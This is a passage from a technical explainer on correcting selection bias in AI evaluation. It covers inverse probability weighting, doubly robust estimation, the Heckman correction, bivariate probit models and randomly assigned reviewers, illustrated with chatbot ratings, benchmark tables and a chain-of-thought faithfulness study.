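so the 240 weighted ratings are worth roughly as much as 121 equally weighted ones. The formula is a rough guide, since it looks only at the weights and ignores how outcomes vary within each topic. It also measures only noise. In the MNAR version, topic weights give an effective sample size of 145 from 272 ratings, which looks slightly better, while the estimate is 20 points too high.

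Analysts often cap large weights. Huang and colleagues describe a version called clipping, which raises every propensity below a chosen floor to that floor. A floor of zero leaves the weights unchanged, and a floor of one makes them all equal, so the estimate is the raw average again. A floor between zero and one reduces noise but introduces some bias.

Capping the weights can change an IPW estimate considerably, as a medical study illustrates. *Observed Clinical and Operational Factors Are Associated with Biomarker Test Utilization* looked at patients tested for respiratory viruses, for whom doctors only sometimes ordered further blood tests. For CK-MB, a marker of heart damage, 8.0% of the results were positive. IPW raised this to 11.1%, but the 4,608 results had an effective sample size of only 1,363. Capping the weights at their 1st and 99th percentiles lowered the estimate to 8.6%, which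 undid about four fifths of the correction. For BNP, a marker of heart strain, the capped estimate was lower than the uncorrected one. The BNP estimate was unstable because 626 episodes of care had an estimated chance below 1% of including the test, and only three of them did include it.

When capping the weights changes the estimate this much, most of the correction came from a few units. Reporting both the capped and uncapped estimates would be more informative than choosing one.

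### Doubly robust estimation

Instead of modelling who leaves a rating, the operator could model the outcome, predicting from each conversation's features whether it failed. Doubly robust estimation combines the two approaches. With m(X) for the predicted failure rate, the estimator is

(1/N) × Σ [m(X) + R(Y − m(X))/π(X)].

Augmented inverse probability weighting starts with a prediction for every conversation, then uses the weighted errors on the rated ones to correct the average prediction. Suppose that there are 2,000 coding conversations and 8,000 chats, and that users rate 8% of the coding conversations and 1% of the chats regardless of outcome. The operator wrongly predicts failure rates of 20% for coding and 10% for chats, so the average prediction is 12%. The 160 rated coding conversations include 16 more failures than predicted. Each rated coding conversation represents 12.5, so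 this adds 16 × 12.5 = 200 failures. The 80 rated chats include 4 fewer failures than predicted. Each rated chat represents 100, so this subtracts 4 × 100 = 400 failures. The net correction is −200 failures in 10,000 conversations, or −2 percentage points, which lowers the estimate from 12% to 10%.

The estimate is also right if the predictions are correct and the propensities are wrong, because the errors then average zero within each topic whatever their weights. If both are wrong, the protection is gone. With the same bad predictions, and a propensity of 2.4% for every conversation, the estimate is 17%. In general, the bias is the average of

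(π − π̂)(μ − m)/π̂,

where π̂ is the estimated propensity and μ the true failure rate given the features. The two errors multiply, so two fairly good models can give a very good estimate.

A doubly robust estimator can still be biased when data are MNAR. When users rate failures five times as often as successes, a model trained on the ratings predicts failure rates of 68.2% and 20.8%. Those predictions match the failure rates in the rated conversations exactly, so the weighted errors sum to zero and the estimate is again 30.3%.

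*Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (Zeng, Arbour and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) applies the method to missing human annotations, assuming MAR and positivity. It also accounts for the similarity between conversations from the same user, which the ratings example has so far ignored. One user may hold dozens of conversations, and treating them as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow. In the extreme case, where everything from the same user is identical, the effective sample size is the number of users. The paper's variance formula therefore adds up each user's contributions before squaring the sum. The theory allows users to have many conversations, but the largest number from any one user must become small compared with the square root of the total number of conversations as that total grows. For 10,000 conversations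 the square root is 100, so one very heavy user could be a problem.

In a simulation with 10,000 observations in clusters of 100, Zeng and colleagues deliberately misspecified one or both models by fitting a straight line to a curved relationship. The true mean was 5, and the table gives the average squared error.

| Outcome model | Propensity model | Outcome model alone | IPW | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
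| Right | Right | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.06 | 2.70 | 0.06 |
| Wrong | Right | 2.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2.06 | 2.69 | 2.58 |

With both models wrong, the doubly robust estimate was worse than the outcome model alone.

Zeng and colleagues also tested the method on OpenAssistant, a collection of 81,937 messages in 9,808 branching conversations that people had labelled for quality, creativity, humour and toxicity. They hid some of the labels, using a rule based on each message's content, and tried to recover the average over all messages. Intervals computed from the remaining labels alone missed the true averages, and the doubly robust estimates came closer. For humour, the interval included the true average only when it allowed for clustering by conversation. In a second test, where the chance that a label was missing depended on the conversation up to that point,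 the correction helped for quality, humour and toxicity, but not clearly for creativity. Because Zeng and colleagues wrote the rule for hiding labels and based it only on recorded features, the data were missing at random (MAR) by construction. It is still unknown whether real annotators skip messages for reasons those features capture.

Text has so many features that propensities are hard to estimate even under MAR. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, simulated raters who drop out and a target population that differs from the one rated. On conversations from PRISM, with GPT-5 in place of human raters on a 1–100 scale, the unweighted average was off by 1.3 points and IPW by 25.5. On DICES, a dataset of human safety ratings on a 1–4 scale, the unweighted average was off by 0.10 and IPW by 0.17. Their IPW estimator did not divide by the sum of the weights,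 which probably explains part of its error on PRISM, since weights that are a quarter too small overall would shrink the estimated average by a quarter.

Doubly robust estimation did better on both PRISM and DICES. Guerdan and colleagues trained a model to produce the weights directly, instead of estimating two quantities and dividing one by the other. With these weights, the error was 0.46 points on PRISM and 0.02 on DICES, and the 95% intervals contained the true value 93% and 86% of the time. With the conventional two-step weights, the DICES intervals contained it only 32% of the time.

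### Scoring reasoning only when the answer is right

In most of these tests, the researchers designed the selection rule themselves. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) studied a filter that evaluators use in practice, in a setting where the researchers could see what it removed.

A language model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before an answer. It is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. One way to test this is to change a step and check whether the answer changes accordingly. Some evaluations run such tests only on questions the model answered correctly. Pan and Pan examined 18 papers and found this kind of restriction in some of the papers' analyses. They did not select the papers systematically, so their findings don't show how common the practice is.

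Pan and Pan's own test uses arithmetic problems in which later values depend on earlier ones. A model first attempts the original problem, then separately receives a version with one intermediate value replaced by a new number. R is 1 if the model solved the original, and Y is 1 if it gives the correct answer to the edited version. A program computes that answer for every edited problem, so Y is known even where R = 0. Pan and Pan could therefore compare the score on problems the model originally solved with the score on all of them.

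| Model | Problems | Original solved | Pass rate, all problems | Pass rate, solved problems | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% | 7.4 (4.3 to 10.4) |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 300 | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% | 6.0 (0.2 to 11.8) |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 200 | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% | 2.4 (−2.6 to 7.2) |
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% | 1.6 (−3.4 to 6.6) |

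The filter raised the scores of all four models. Two of the increases are within sampling error on their own, but a pooled test shows a clear association between solving the original and passing the edited version. This association remains significant when GLM-5.3 is excluded.

Difficulty is an obvious explanation. A model may be less likely both to solve a hard problem and to pass its edited version, so keeping only the solved problems would favour easy ones. Pan and Pan therefore used each problem's operation count, their term for the number of steps open to editing, as a recorded feature. They weighted each solved problem by one over the estimated chance of solving a problem with that count. If the data had been MAR given the operation count, weighting would have returned GLM-5.3's score to about 50.7%.

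Weighting with propensities from a logistic regression lowered the estimate only to 56.4%, which removed 23% of the gap. Using the observed share of problems solved at each operation count instead lowered it to 55.5% and removed 34%. Large weights do not explain the remaining gap. With the logistic propensities, the largest weight was 3.83, and the 515 solved problems had an effective sample size of 472. An analyst with only the solved problems' scores would have found nothing wrong with this correction.

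The results at each operation count show why it fell short.

| Operation count | Problems | Original solved | Pass rate, all | Pass rate, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 75% | 92.2% | 94.2% |
| 2 | 104 | 66% | 75.0% | 73.9% |
| 3 | 232 | 56% | 37.9% | 40.8% |
| 5 | 223 | 51% | 42.6% | 49.6% |
| 7 | 100 | 42% | 32.0% | 40.5% |
| 8 | 123 | 36% | 41.5% | 50.0% |
| 11 | 103 | 30% | 55.3% | 61.3% |

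Weighting can restore the right mix of operation counts, but at every count except two, the solved problems still pass more often than the full set of problems with that count. The data are therefore MNAR even given the operation count. The count is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, since GLM-5.3 passed more of the 11-operation problems than of those with three to eight. A richer set of features might remove more of the gap, but nobody could tell from the solved problems alone when it had removed enough.

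Pan and Pan do not know what causes the rest. One possible cause is that some models reach the right answer by a shortcut, such as copying a hint, so the filter changes the mix of strategies as well as the mix of problems. They planted hints in the problems and detected no copying in the main runs, but their detector would miss a model that used a correct hint without mentioning it, and most of the hints were correct.

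The gap may differ in size on other tasks, since all the main results come from arithmetic. The logic problems were too easy. GLM-5.3 solved 99.5% of them, so the filter had almost nothing to remove. Missing or unreadable responses counted as failures, but dropping them changed the GLM-5.3 gap only from 7.4 to 7.1 points. Passing the edited version after failing the original is harder to interpret. It may reflect faithful reasoning, or the model may have made a mistake only the first time.

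For problems like these, no correction is needed, because the evaluator can run and score the edited version of every problem. Pan and Pan recommend doing so whenever possible. Most questions in ordinary language have no program that can compute the right answer after an edit. For those, Pan and Pan advise evaluators to state that the score covers only correctly answered questions.

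## What does the Heckman correction need in order to work?

The Heckman correction needs recorded features for every unit, even those whose outcomes are missing. It also assumes that the errors in its selection and outcome equations follow a joint normal distribution. To give usable answers, it nearly always also needs a variable that affects whether the outcome is observed but has no effect on the outcome itself. The economist James Heckman developed the method in the 1970s to study labour supply, where only people with jobs have a wage to record. When outcomes are missing not at random (MNAR), weighting by features leaves a bias. Heckman's method estimates how strongly selection depends on the outcome and subtracts the resulting bias.

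The standard Heckman correction is for outcomes on a continuous scale, so benchmark scores make a better first example than good and bad ratings. Suppose an evaluator wants the average score of many models on many benchmarks, but developers publish only some of the results. For each model and benchmark, Y is the score in percentage points, and R is 1 if the developer published it and 0 otherwise. The evaluator knows every model's size and every benchmark's subject, even when the score is unpublished.

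### Two equations with correlated errors

The selection equation describes which results developers publish, and the outcome equation describes the scores:

R = 1 if wγ + u > 0, and R = 0 otherwise

Y = xβ + ε

Here w holds the features that influence publication, x holds the features that influence the score, and γ and β are their coefficients. The sum wγ is the selection index, and a higher index means publication is more likely. The errors u and ε capture everything the features leave out. Their standard deviations are 1 (by convention) and σ. The model assumes that the two errors are jointly normal with correlation ρ. If ρ is zero, the scores are missing at random (MAR) given the features. If ρ is positive, developers are more likely to publish when a model scores better than its features would predict, and the scores are MNAR.

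The size of the bias follows in two steps. Joint normality means that ε equals ρσu plus noise unrelated to u. A developer publishes a result when u is greater than −wγ, so the average error among published scores is

E[ε | R = 1] = ρσ × E[u | u > −wγ].

The mean of a standard normal variable above a cutoff of −a is φ(a)/Φ(a), where φ is the height of the bell curve and Φ is the area to the left of a point. (Integrating uφ(u) from −a upward gives φ(a), and the chance of being above −a is Φ(a).) This ratio is called the inverse Mills ratio and written λ. Published scores therefore average

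E[Y | x, w, R = 1] = xβ + ρσλ(wγ).

The table shows the bias when ρ = 0.5 and σ = 10 points.

| Selection index | Chance of publication | λ | Bias in published scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 93% | 0.14 | 0.7 points |
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 4.0 points |
| −1.5 | 7% | 1.94 | 9.7 points |

If the features predict a score of 60, the published scores average 64.0 where developers publish half their results and 69.7 where they publish one in fifteen.

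Heckman's *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error* (1979) treats selection bias as a form of omitted-variable bias. An ordinary regression on the published scores leaves out λ, so the other coefficients absorb its effect. Once the analyst has estimated λ, they can add it to the regression like any other variable.

### Two ways to fit the model

The two-step method first fits a probit regression to predict R from w, using every result, published or not. This gives an estimate of γ and so a value of λ for each result. The second step regresses the published scores on x and λ. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and xβ estimates the average score of all results with features x. Averaging xβ over the full list of models and benchmarks gives the estimand.

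The first step of the Heckman correction is a probit regression that compares published with unpublished results. An evaluator whose data are truncated has no list of the unpublished results, so they can't run this regression.

Software makes the calculation easy, but researchers who do it by hand can easily make mistakes. *Is the Magic Still There?* (Bushway, Johnson and Slocum, 2007) reviewed 25 articles from the journal *Criminology* that used the correction in some form. Fewer than a quarter used a probit regression in the first step, and only three clearly computed the inverse Mills ratio. Many seem to have inserted the predicted probability of selection instead. None of the articles discussed adjusting the standard errors. The ordinary formula gets these wrong because λ is an estimate and because selection changes the spread of the errors. In Bushway and colleagues' own analysis, the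 unadjusted standard errors were 10–30% too small.

Maximum likelihood fits both equations at once. An unpublished result contributes Φ(−wγ), its chance of staying unpublished. A published score y contributes

φ(e)/σ × Φ((wγ + ρe)/√(1 − ρ²)), where e = (y − xβ)/σ.

The first factor is the probability density of that score, and the second is the chance that a developer would publish it. The computer then searches for the values of β, γ, σ and ρ that maximize the product over all results.

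Maximum likelihood is more precise if the errors are normal, while the two-step method is less sensitive to departures from normality, according to *Bayesian Robust Inference of Sample Selection Using Selection-t Models* (2014). Toomet and Henningsen (2008), in *Sample Selection Models in R*, recount that Heckman suggested the two-step method for exploratory work because in 1976 a two-step fit cost $15 and a maximum-likelihood fit cost $700.

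The maximum-likelihood search can also stop before it reaches the best-fitting solution. Toomet and Henningsen refitted a textbook model of women's wages from a different starting point, and the search stopped with ρ at almost 1. When they began with a more robust search method, they found a solution that fitted the data better than the one published in the textbook. Anyone using maximum likelihood should therefore try several starting points.

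### What an excluded variable contributes

An exclusion restriction is the assumption that some variable belongs in w but not in x. Suppose a journal gives randomly chosen authors room for an extra table, and that this raises the selection index of their results from −1.5 to 0. The results are otherwise alike. Published scores average 69.7 among authors without the extra room and 64.0 among those with it. Page space cannot change how well a model performs, so the 5.7-point gap must come from selection. The values of λ for the two groups are 1.94 and 0.80, a difference of 1.14, so ρσ = 5.7/1.14 = 5. The average score of all results, published and unpublished, is then 64.0 − 5 × 0.80 = 60.

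Suppose the two groups differ in model size instead. Larger models may have different scores as well as different chances of publication, so the gap could be real, due to selection, or both. There are two published averages and three unknowns: ρσ and an average score for each group.

Having many model sizes helps only because the standard model assumes that scores change linearly with the features, while λ follows a curve. Any bend in the published scores then counts as evidence of selection. But λ is almost straight over the range that matters most. Between selection indexes of −1 and 1, where the chance of publication runs from 16% to 84%, the correlation between λ and the index is about −0.995. With ρσ = 5, the bias over this range stays within 0.3 points of a straight line, and the evaluator would have to detect that bend among scores that scatter by 10 points. This correlation makes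 the standard error of the λ coefficient about ten times what it would be if λ were unrelated to the features.

The problem is common in practice. Bushway and colleagues cite two studies of criminal sentencing in which λ had a correlation of at least 0.9 with crime severity. The researchers could fit their models only by leaving severity out of the equation for sentence length, even though it obviously makes sentences longer.

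Toomet and Henningsen simulated the effect in samples of 500 units. The true correlation between the errors was −0.7, and the true intercept, which sets the average level of the outcome, was 0. The table gives their maximum-likelihood estimates with standard errors.

| Excluded variable | Range of the selection feature | Estimated ρ | Estimated intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 to 1 | −0.54 ± 0.15 | 0.00 ± 0.13 |
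| No | 0 to 1 | −0.13 ± 0.73 | −0.55 ± 0.56 |
| No | −5 to 5 | −0.77 ± 0.09 | 0.19 ± 0.14 |

In the middle row the model is entirely correct, but the standard error of ρ is so large that the data are compatible with strong selection in either direction.

In *Choosing between sample selection model and multi part model*, Duan, Manning and Morris (1984) objected that the selection model has poor numerical properties and depends on untestable assumptions. Part of their argument, which concerned medical spending, was about the estimand. A person who sees no doctor spends nothing, and that zero is an actual outcome, but Heckman's model estimates what the person would have spent if they had seen one. Evaluators face the same choice when an AI refuses a benchmark question, because they can either count the refusal as the outcome or estimate how the AI would have scored if it had answered.

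*The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique* (Puhani, 2000) reviews simulation studies and recommends checking for collinearity before choosing an estimator. If λ is close to a linear combination of the features, Puhani considers an ordinary regression on the selected units the most robust of the simple options. That regression still has the selection bias, but its estimate can be closer to the truth than a corrected estimate with a huge standard error. Bushway and colleagues give the same reason for sometimes preferring it. They also warn against running both estimators and concluding that selection is harmless if the answers agree, because agreement is informative only if the correction was valid.

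A good excluded variable has to predict selection well and have no direct effect on the outcome, and few variables meet both conditions. Only four of the 25 criminology articles had one that Bushway and colleagues thought potentially valid. One study of delinquency used depression and dating behaviour to predict which adolescents had jobs. Depression could plausibly affect delinquency directly, which would make the correction wrong. For AI evaluations, randomly assigned reviewers are a more promising source of such variables.

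*On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model* (Mai and Wu, 2023) proposes an algorithm that chooses which features to leave out of the outcome equation. It looks for a choice that predicts the observed outcomes well and gives a ρ within a range the user considers plausible. But selection can hide a feature's effect, so a feature that matters can look irrelevant among the observed outcomes. The result therefore depends heavily on the user's range for ρ.

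### The case for doing without one

Defenders of the method reply that collinearity is a matter of degree. In the last row of Toomet and Henningsen's table, the feature varies so widely that the estimates are precise with no excluded variable. When the selection index is above 2, almost every outcome is observed and λ is close to zero, so the outcome equation can be estimated from these units with hardly any bias. In the benchmark example, these units would be results that practically every developer publishes. Leung and Yu, in *Collinearity and two-step estimation of sample selection models*, also argue that earlier work misunderstood where the collinearity comes from, and propose remedies.

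Relying on the well-observed units means fitting a line mostly to popular benchmarks and extending it to the ones developers seldom report. If model size affects scores differently on those seldom-reported benchmarks, the extended line is wrong, and there are few published scores to check it against.

*Poisson Regression under Multivariate Sample Selection* (2026) proves that, in a model of counts with several selection stages, joint normality and enough variation in the features identify the outcome coefficients without an exclusion restriction. But identification only means that unlimited data would determine the coefficients. The model in the middle row of Toomet and Henningsen's table is also identified, yet 500 units were far too few to make it useful.

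Kim and Lee (2025), in *Point-identifying semiparametric sample selection models with no excluded variable*, drop the normality assumption as well. They assume that the bias is an unknown but smooth function of the probability of selection alone. If a small model and a large one are equally likely to have their scores published, their published averages then have the same bias, and subtracting one from the other gives the true difference between their average scores. *Locally robust semiparametric estimation of sample selection models without exclusion restrictions* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a particular error distribution.

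Kim and Lee's approach needs at least one continuous feature and an outcome equation that is linear in the included features. The selection probability must also depend on the features in a more complicated way than through the single weighted sum that an ordinary probit equation allows. An evaluator can check this last condition because there is a record of whether each result was published.

The method does not identify the intercept, which is the more serious limitation for evaluation. Kim and Lee set the intercept to zero because they cannot separate it from the selection bias. This does not matter much for their application, because they study differences in wages between racial groups and between men and women. An evaluator could similarly learn how scores change with model size without it. But the average score over all results depends on the intercept, and Kim and Lee point out that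 earlier methods for identifying it require both an exclusion restriction and units that are almost certain to be observed.

### When the errors are not normal

The shape of the errors still matters when there is an excluded variable. Toomet and Henningsen simulated strongly skewed errors in a related model, in which every unit reveals one of two possible outcomes. With an excluded variable, the search usually had trouble finding a solution, and one fit put an intercept at −0.71 when the true value was 0, though the software warned of a problem with that fit. Without an excluded variable, another fit finished with no warning and estimated the same intercept at −0.55. Its standard error of 0.06 would have made a reader confident in the estimate, which was almost nine standard errors from the true value.

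Skewed errors may also make maximum likelihood estimates show selection where there is none. According to *On testing sample selection bias under the multicollinearity problem*, this can happen when collinearity is severe, and the apparent selection can be extreme. Benchmark scores are a risky case because they cannot exceed 100%, so strong models' scores bunch up below that ceiling and are skewed even if developers publish everything.

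*Bayesian Robust Inference of Sample Selection Using Selection-t Models* replaces the normal distribution with the t distribution, which makes extreme values more likely. This handles outliers better, but the t distribution is also symmetric, so it would not describe scores bunched below a ceiling.

### Pass/fail outcomes

User ratings are either good or bad, so the second step of Heckman's method, a linear regression with normal errors, does not fit them. Several criminologists put λ, or a substitute for it, into a logistic regression instead. Bushway and colleagues call this a mistake because the algebra behind λ does not hold for logistic regression.

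The usual replacement is the bivariate probit model, which also gives the outcome a hidden continuous scale. A conversation fails if xβ + ε > 0, with ε now scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and a user rates it if wγ + u > 0. The two errors again have correlation ρ. *Learning From Labeled And Unlabeled Data* (Chawla and Karakoulas, 2005) brought the model into machine learning for problems such as predicting loan defaults, where lenders see the outcome only for the applicants they accept. Analysts fit the model by maximum likelihood, with one term for rated failures, one for rated successes and one for unrated conversations.

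In the ratings example, this model's estimate of the failure rate depends heavily on ρ. With no features, the ratings again supply two numbers for three unknowns, which are now the failure rate, the rating rate and ρ. A ρ of about 0.41 gives the true failure rate of 10%, a ρ of zero gives 35.7% and a ρ of about −0.16 gives 50%, and all three fit the ratings perfectly. *Distribution Regression with Sample Selection* (2018) describes the same problem of too few numbers for any outcome that an analyst divides at a threshold.

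An excluded variable gives the analyst more numbers to work with, but *Distribution Regression with Sample Selection* shows that the analyst must also assume that ρ stays the same when the variable changes. This assumption can fail even if the variable is randomly assigned. In the earlier example, a more prominent rating request, shown to a random half of users, doubled both rating rates and left the share of bad ratings at 35.7% in both halves. In the bivariate probit model, this means that ρ rose from about 0.41 to about 0.47. If ρ had stayed at 0.41, the bad share would have fallen to about 31% as more people responded. Because it did not fall, the best-fitting constant ρ is zero, and the estimated failure rate is 35.7%. The correction removed none of the bias, even though the request was random, had no effect on the conversations and strongly affected who left a rating.

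### A simulation with and without an excluded variable

*Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, by Gunner Levi Howe, tests the correction on simulated data, where the truth is known. Howe generated 2,000 units at a time with a single feature, a wavy relationship between feature and outcome, and normal errors with σ = 0.5. About half the units were selected, and units with a high value of the feature were unlikely to be selected. In one version, selection also depended on a random variable unrelated to the outcome, which served as a valid excluded variable. The other version had no excluded variable.

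Howe replaced the straight line in the outcome equation with neural networks. He trained five at a time and counted the differences between their predictions as part of the uncertainty. Each method produced intervals meant to contain 90% of new outcomes. The table gives the results for ρ = 0.9 where the chance of selection was 30% or less.

| Excluded variable | Method | New outcomes inside the 90% interval | Bias of the predicted mean |
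|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No correction | 64.4% | 0.441 |
| Yes | Weighting with exact propensities | 43.1% | 0.678 |
| Yes | Heckman, two-step | 88.9% | 0.002 |
| Yes | Heckman, maximum likelihood | 89.1% | close to 0 |
| No | Heckman, two-step | 40.3% | 0.778 |
| No | Heckman, maximum likelihood | 84.7% | 0.582 |

The weights came from the true probability of selection given the feature and the excluded variable, so they had no estimation error. They did worse than no correction because they give the most influence to units that were unlikely to be selected, which have the largest λ and so the largest bias.

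Both Heckman estimators removed nearly all the bias when they included the excluded variable. With ρ fixed at zero, the same two-equation network covered only 69.3% of outcomes, so the improvement came from modelling the correlation, not from adding the second equation.

Without the excluded variable, the two-step estimate was off by more than one and a half times the standard deviation of the errors. Its coverage dropped from 88.9% to 40.3%, but part of that drop has another cause. The excluded variable had also led to some units being selected by chance, regardless of their errors, so removing it made the selected units less representative even before any correction. Coverage with no correction fell from 64.4% to 28.8%. The two-step correction still helped a little, but not enough to be reliable.

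Without the excluded variable, maximum likelihood estimated ρ as 0.14 instead of 0.9, yet its intervals covered 84.7% of outcomes, close to the intended 90%. The five networks' predictions differed so much that their combined interval was wide enough to include most outcomes despite being in the wrong place. With errors of this size, a correctly centred 90% interval extends about 0.8 in each direction, while one centred 0.58 too high can cover 85% if it extends about 1.1. That may be tolerable for predicting single outcomes, but an evaluator who wants the average gets an answer that is 0.58 too high. Evaluators therefore need to consider bias along with coverage, but outside a simulation they don't know the bias.

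Without an excluded variable, λ is just another function of the features in the outcome equation, so a flexible network fitted to that equation can reproduce λ. Even with an excluded variable, Howe found that maximum likelihood worked only after training the network for a while with ρ held at zero. In a trial run without this warm-up, the estimate of ρ was 0.16, when the true value was 0.8. Howe recommends the two-step method as the default because it estimates selection before the network is trained on any outcomes.

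The correction also did well on real data about Californian house prices and wine quality, from which Howe removed outcomes by a rule that used an excluded variable. Where selection was unlikely, the two-step method had the smallest calibration error (the gap between the intended and actual coverage of intervals at various levels) of any method that used only the selected outcomes. For house prices, its error was 0.051, against 0.201 with no correction and 0.235 with exact weights. Some other methods covered as many outcomes, but only by making every interval wide. These tests show that the correction works reasonably well on real outcome data, but not how it handles selection by real people, since the rule for removing outcomes was built to suit the model.

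### Fitting the model to published benchmark tables

Howe also applied the method to scores that researchers had chosen to report. The data came from Papers with Code, a website that collected benchmark results from published papers until it closed in 2025. For each task, Howe took the eight datasets that papers reported most often and treated every missing score as an unselected outcome. Both equations used the same features, the dataset and an estimate of the model's ability from its other scores, so there was no excluded variable.

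Of 13 fits, 8 ended at the boundary, where ρ is exactly 1 or −1. Taken literally, this means that the unexplained part of a score completely determines the unexplained part of the decision to publish it. It also produces the largest correction the model allows. With σ = 10 points and a selection index of −1.5, ρ = 1 lowers the expected score by 19.4 points and ρ = −1 raises it by the same amount.

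A boundary value can be correct, since the true ρ would be 1 if researchers published a score exactly when it passed some threshold. When Toomet and Henningsen simulated such selection, maximum likelihood got stuck at 1 and the two-step method gave an impossible correlation of 1.15. Non-normal scores or near-collinearity between λ and the features can also push the estimate of ρ to the boundary. Howe blames the lack of an excluded variable, which is the most likely explanation for so many failures at once, but the fits alone don't show which of the three causes is responsible.

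The other estimates are not much more reassuring. Howe estimated how selectively papers that reported results on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition dataset, also reported them on a relabelled version called ImageNet-ReaL. The estimate was ρ = 0.87, which would mean that researchers favour scores that beat expectations. For machine translation it was −0.90, which would mean, implausibly, that they prefer to publish disappointing scores. Howe presents the exercise as a caution rather than as a set of estimates.

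An evaluator should not use fits like these to adjust a leaderboard. Researchers also obtained some of the missing scores and left them out, while nobody ever produced the others, and a single ρ cannot describe both kinds. A correction would need a variable that affects reporting but not performance. Howe suggests the page limits of journals and conferences, or dataset release dates. Page limits would work only if stricter venues did not attract better or worse models. Using release dates would require controlling for each model's age, because papers that predate a dataset also describe older and usually weaker models.

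## Can an AI judge or a randomly assigned reviewer supply the missing information?

An LLM judge, meaning a language model used to grade conversations, can supply the missing information if it is as accurate on unrated conversations as on rated ones with the same outcome. A randomly assigned reviewer usually supplies less, because random assignment alone gives only a range of possible failure rates. The reviewer is an instrument and the judge is a shadow variable:

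- An **instrument** Z affects whether an outcome is observed but is unrelated to the outcome. Formally, Z is independent of Y given X, and R depends on Z given X.
- A **shadow variable** W is related to the outcome but, given the outcome, is unrelated to whether it is observed. Formally, W is independent of R given Y and X, and Y depends on W given X.

The excluded variable in the Heckman model is an instrument. Without further assumptions, an instrument gives only bounds on the failure rate. A shadow variable can identify the rate exactly if it takes at least as many values as the outcome.

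### Random rating requests and incentives

In the earlier example, a more prominent rating request, shown to a random half of users, doubles the usual rating rates of 10% for failures and 2% for successes. With the ordinary request, 1% of conversations are known failures and 97.2% are unrated, so the failure rate could be anything from 1% to 98.2%. With the prominent request, the range is 2% to 96.4%. Both halves have the same true failure rate because the request was assigned at random, so the rate must lie in both ranges. Combining them narrows the ordinary request's range only slightly, to 2% to 96.4%.

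Stronger encouragement may not help much when few people respond. In a survey of researchers, *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) raised the response rate from 1.9% to about 4.5% with randomised incentives and reminders. For a yes-or-no question, the bounds from such a survey would still span at least 91 percentage points.

To get a single number, the operator can divide the increase in bad ratings by the increase in all ratings, which gives (2% − 1%)/(5.6% − 2.8%) = 35.7%. If the prominent request discourages nobody from rating, this is the failure rate among conversations that users rated only because of the request. Applying it to other conversations requires another assumption.

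*A Multiplicative Instrumental Variable Model for Data Missing Not-at-Random* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2025) proves that the ratio equals the average among all the missing outcomes if the instrument changes the chance of nonresponse by the same proportion whatever the outcome. The newly persuaded users are then like a random sample of those who would otherwise not have left a rating. If the prominent request had persuaded 5% of such users after both failures and successes, the rating rates would have risen to 14.5% for failures and 6.9% for successes, and the ratio would have been 9.3%, the true failure rate among unrated conversations. Doubling both original rates instead persuades 11% of the users who would have left a failure unrated but only 2% of those who would have left a success unrated, so the ratio is far too high.

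Zhang and colleagues apply the model to a survey in Botswana where many people declined an HIV test. The survey assigned interviewers at random, and the model assumes that an interviewer's persuasiveness does not interact with people's own reasons for declining. This assumption is plausible, but the data on people who took the test can't establish it.

*Selection in Surveys* shows how unusual people persuaded by incentives can be, using a Norwegian labour-market survey with administrative records for everyone invited. The highest incentives raised participation from 45.7% to 51.6%. Of the people who took part only because of them, an estimated 102% (standard error 20 points) had been employed before the 2020 lockdown, compared with 63% of people who took part without an incentive and 57% of the whole population. Using the incentives narrowed the bounds on employment only from 30–83% to 34–83%.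 Also assuming that nonparticipants differed from participants in the direction the incentives suggested made the bounds much narrower, but they missed the true value for all six outcomes studied.

This is probably because some nonparticipants had seen the invitation and declined, while others had never seen it, and the two groups differed from participants in opposite directions. A model that distinguished between them did better. Chatbot users may be divided in the same way, since some decline to rate and others never notice the button. A larger reward would mainly provide information about those who decline.

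### Reviewers of differing strictness

Random assignment can be more useful with reviewers, who may examine a large share of cases. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) studies settings such as bail, where a court learns whether a defendant reoffends only if a judge releases them. If judges are randomly assigned, the judge's identity can serve as an instrument, because one judge might release a defendant whom another would detain.

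Suppose an AI company randomly assigns 1,000 transcripts to each of two reviewers, who skim them and choose which to investigate. An investigation always reveals whether the chatbot failed. Each reviewer's 1,000 transcripts include 100 failures. The table shows two possible versions of reviewer B.

| Reviewer | Failures investigated | Successes investigated | Possible failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
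| A | 80 of 100 | 360 of 900 | 8% to 64% |
| B, if more thorough | 90 of 100 | 450 of 900 | 9% to 55% |
| B, if more perceptive | 90 of 100 | 360 of 900 | 9% to 64% |

The bottom of each range assumes that every uninvestigated transcript is a success, and the top assumes that every one is a failure. With z for the reviewer, the combined bounds are

max over z of P(Y = 1, R = 1 | X, z) ≤ P(Y = 1 | X) ≤ min over z of [P(Y = 1, R = 1 | X, z) + P(R = 0 | X, z)].

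Reviewer A and the thorough B together give bounds of 9% to 55%. Chen, Li and Mao prove that these bounds are tight, so a narrower range would need a further assumption.

They also give a formula for the exact rate, Cov(RY, Z | X)/Cov(R, Z | X). With two reviewers, this is the number of extra failures found divided by the number of extra transcripts investigated. The thorough B finds 10 more failures than A in 100 more investigations, and the formula correctly gives 10%. The perceptive B finds 10 more failures in only 10 more investigations, but the formula gives 100%.

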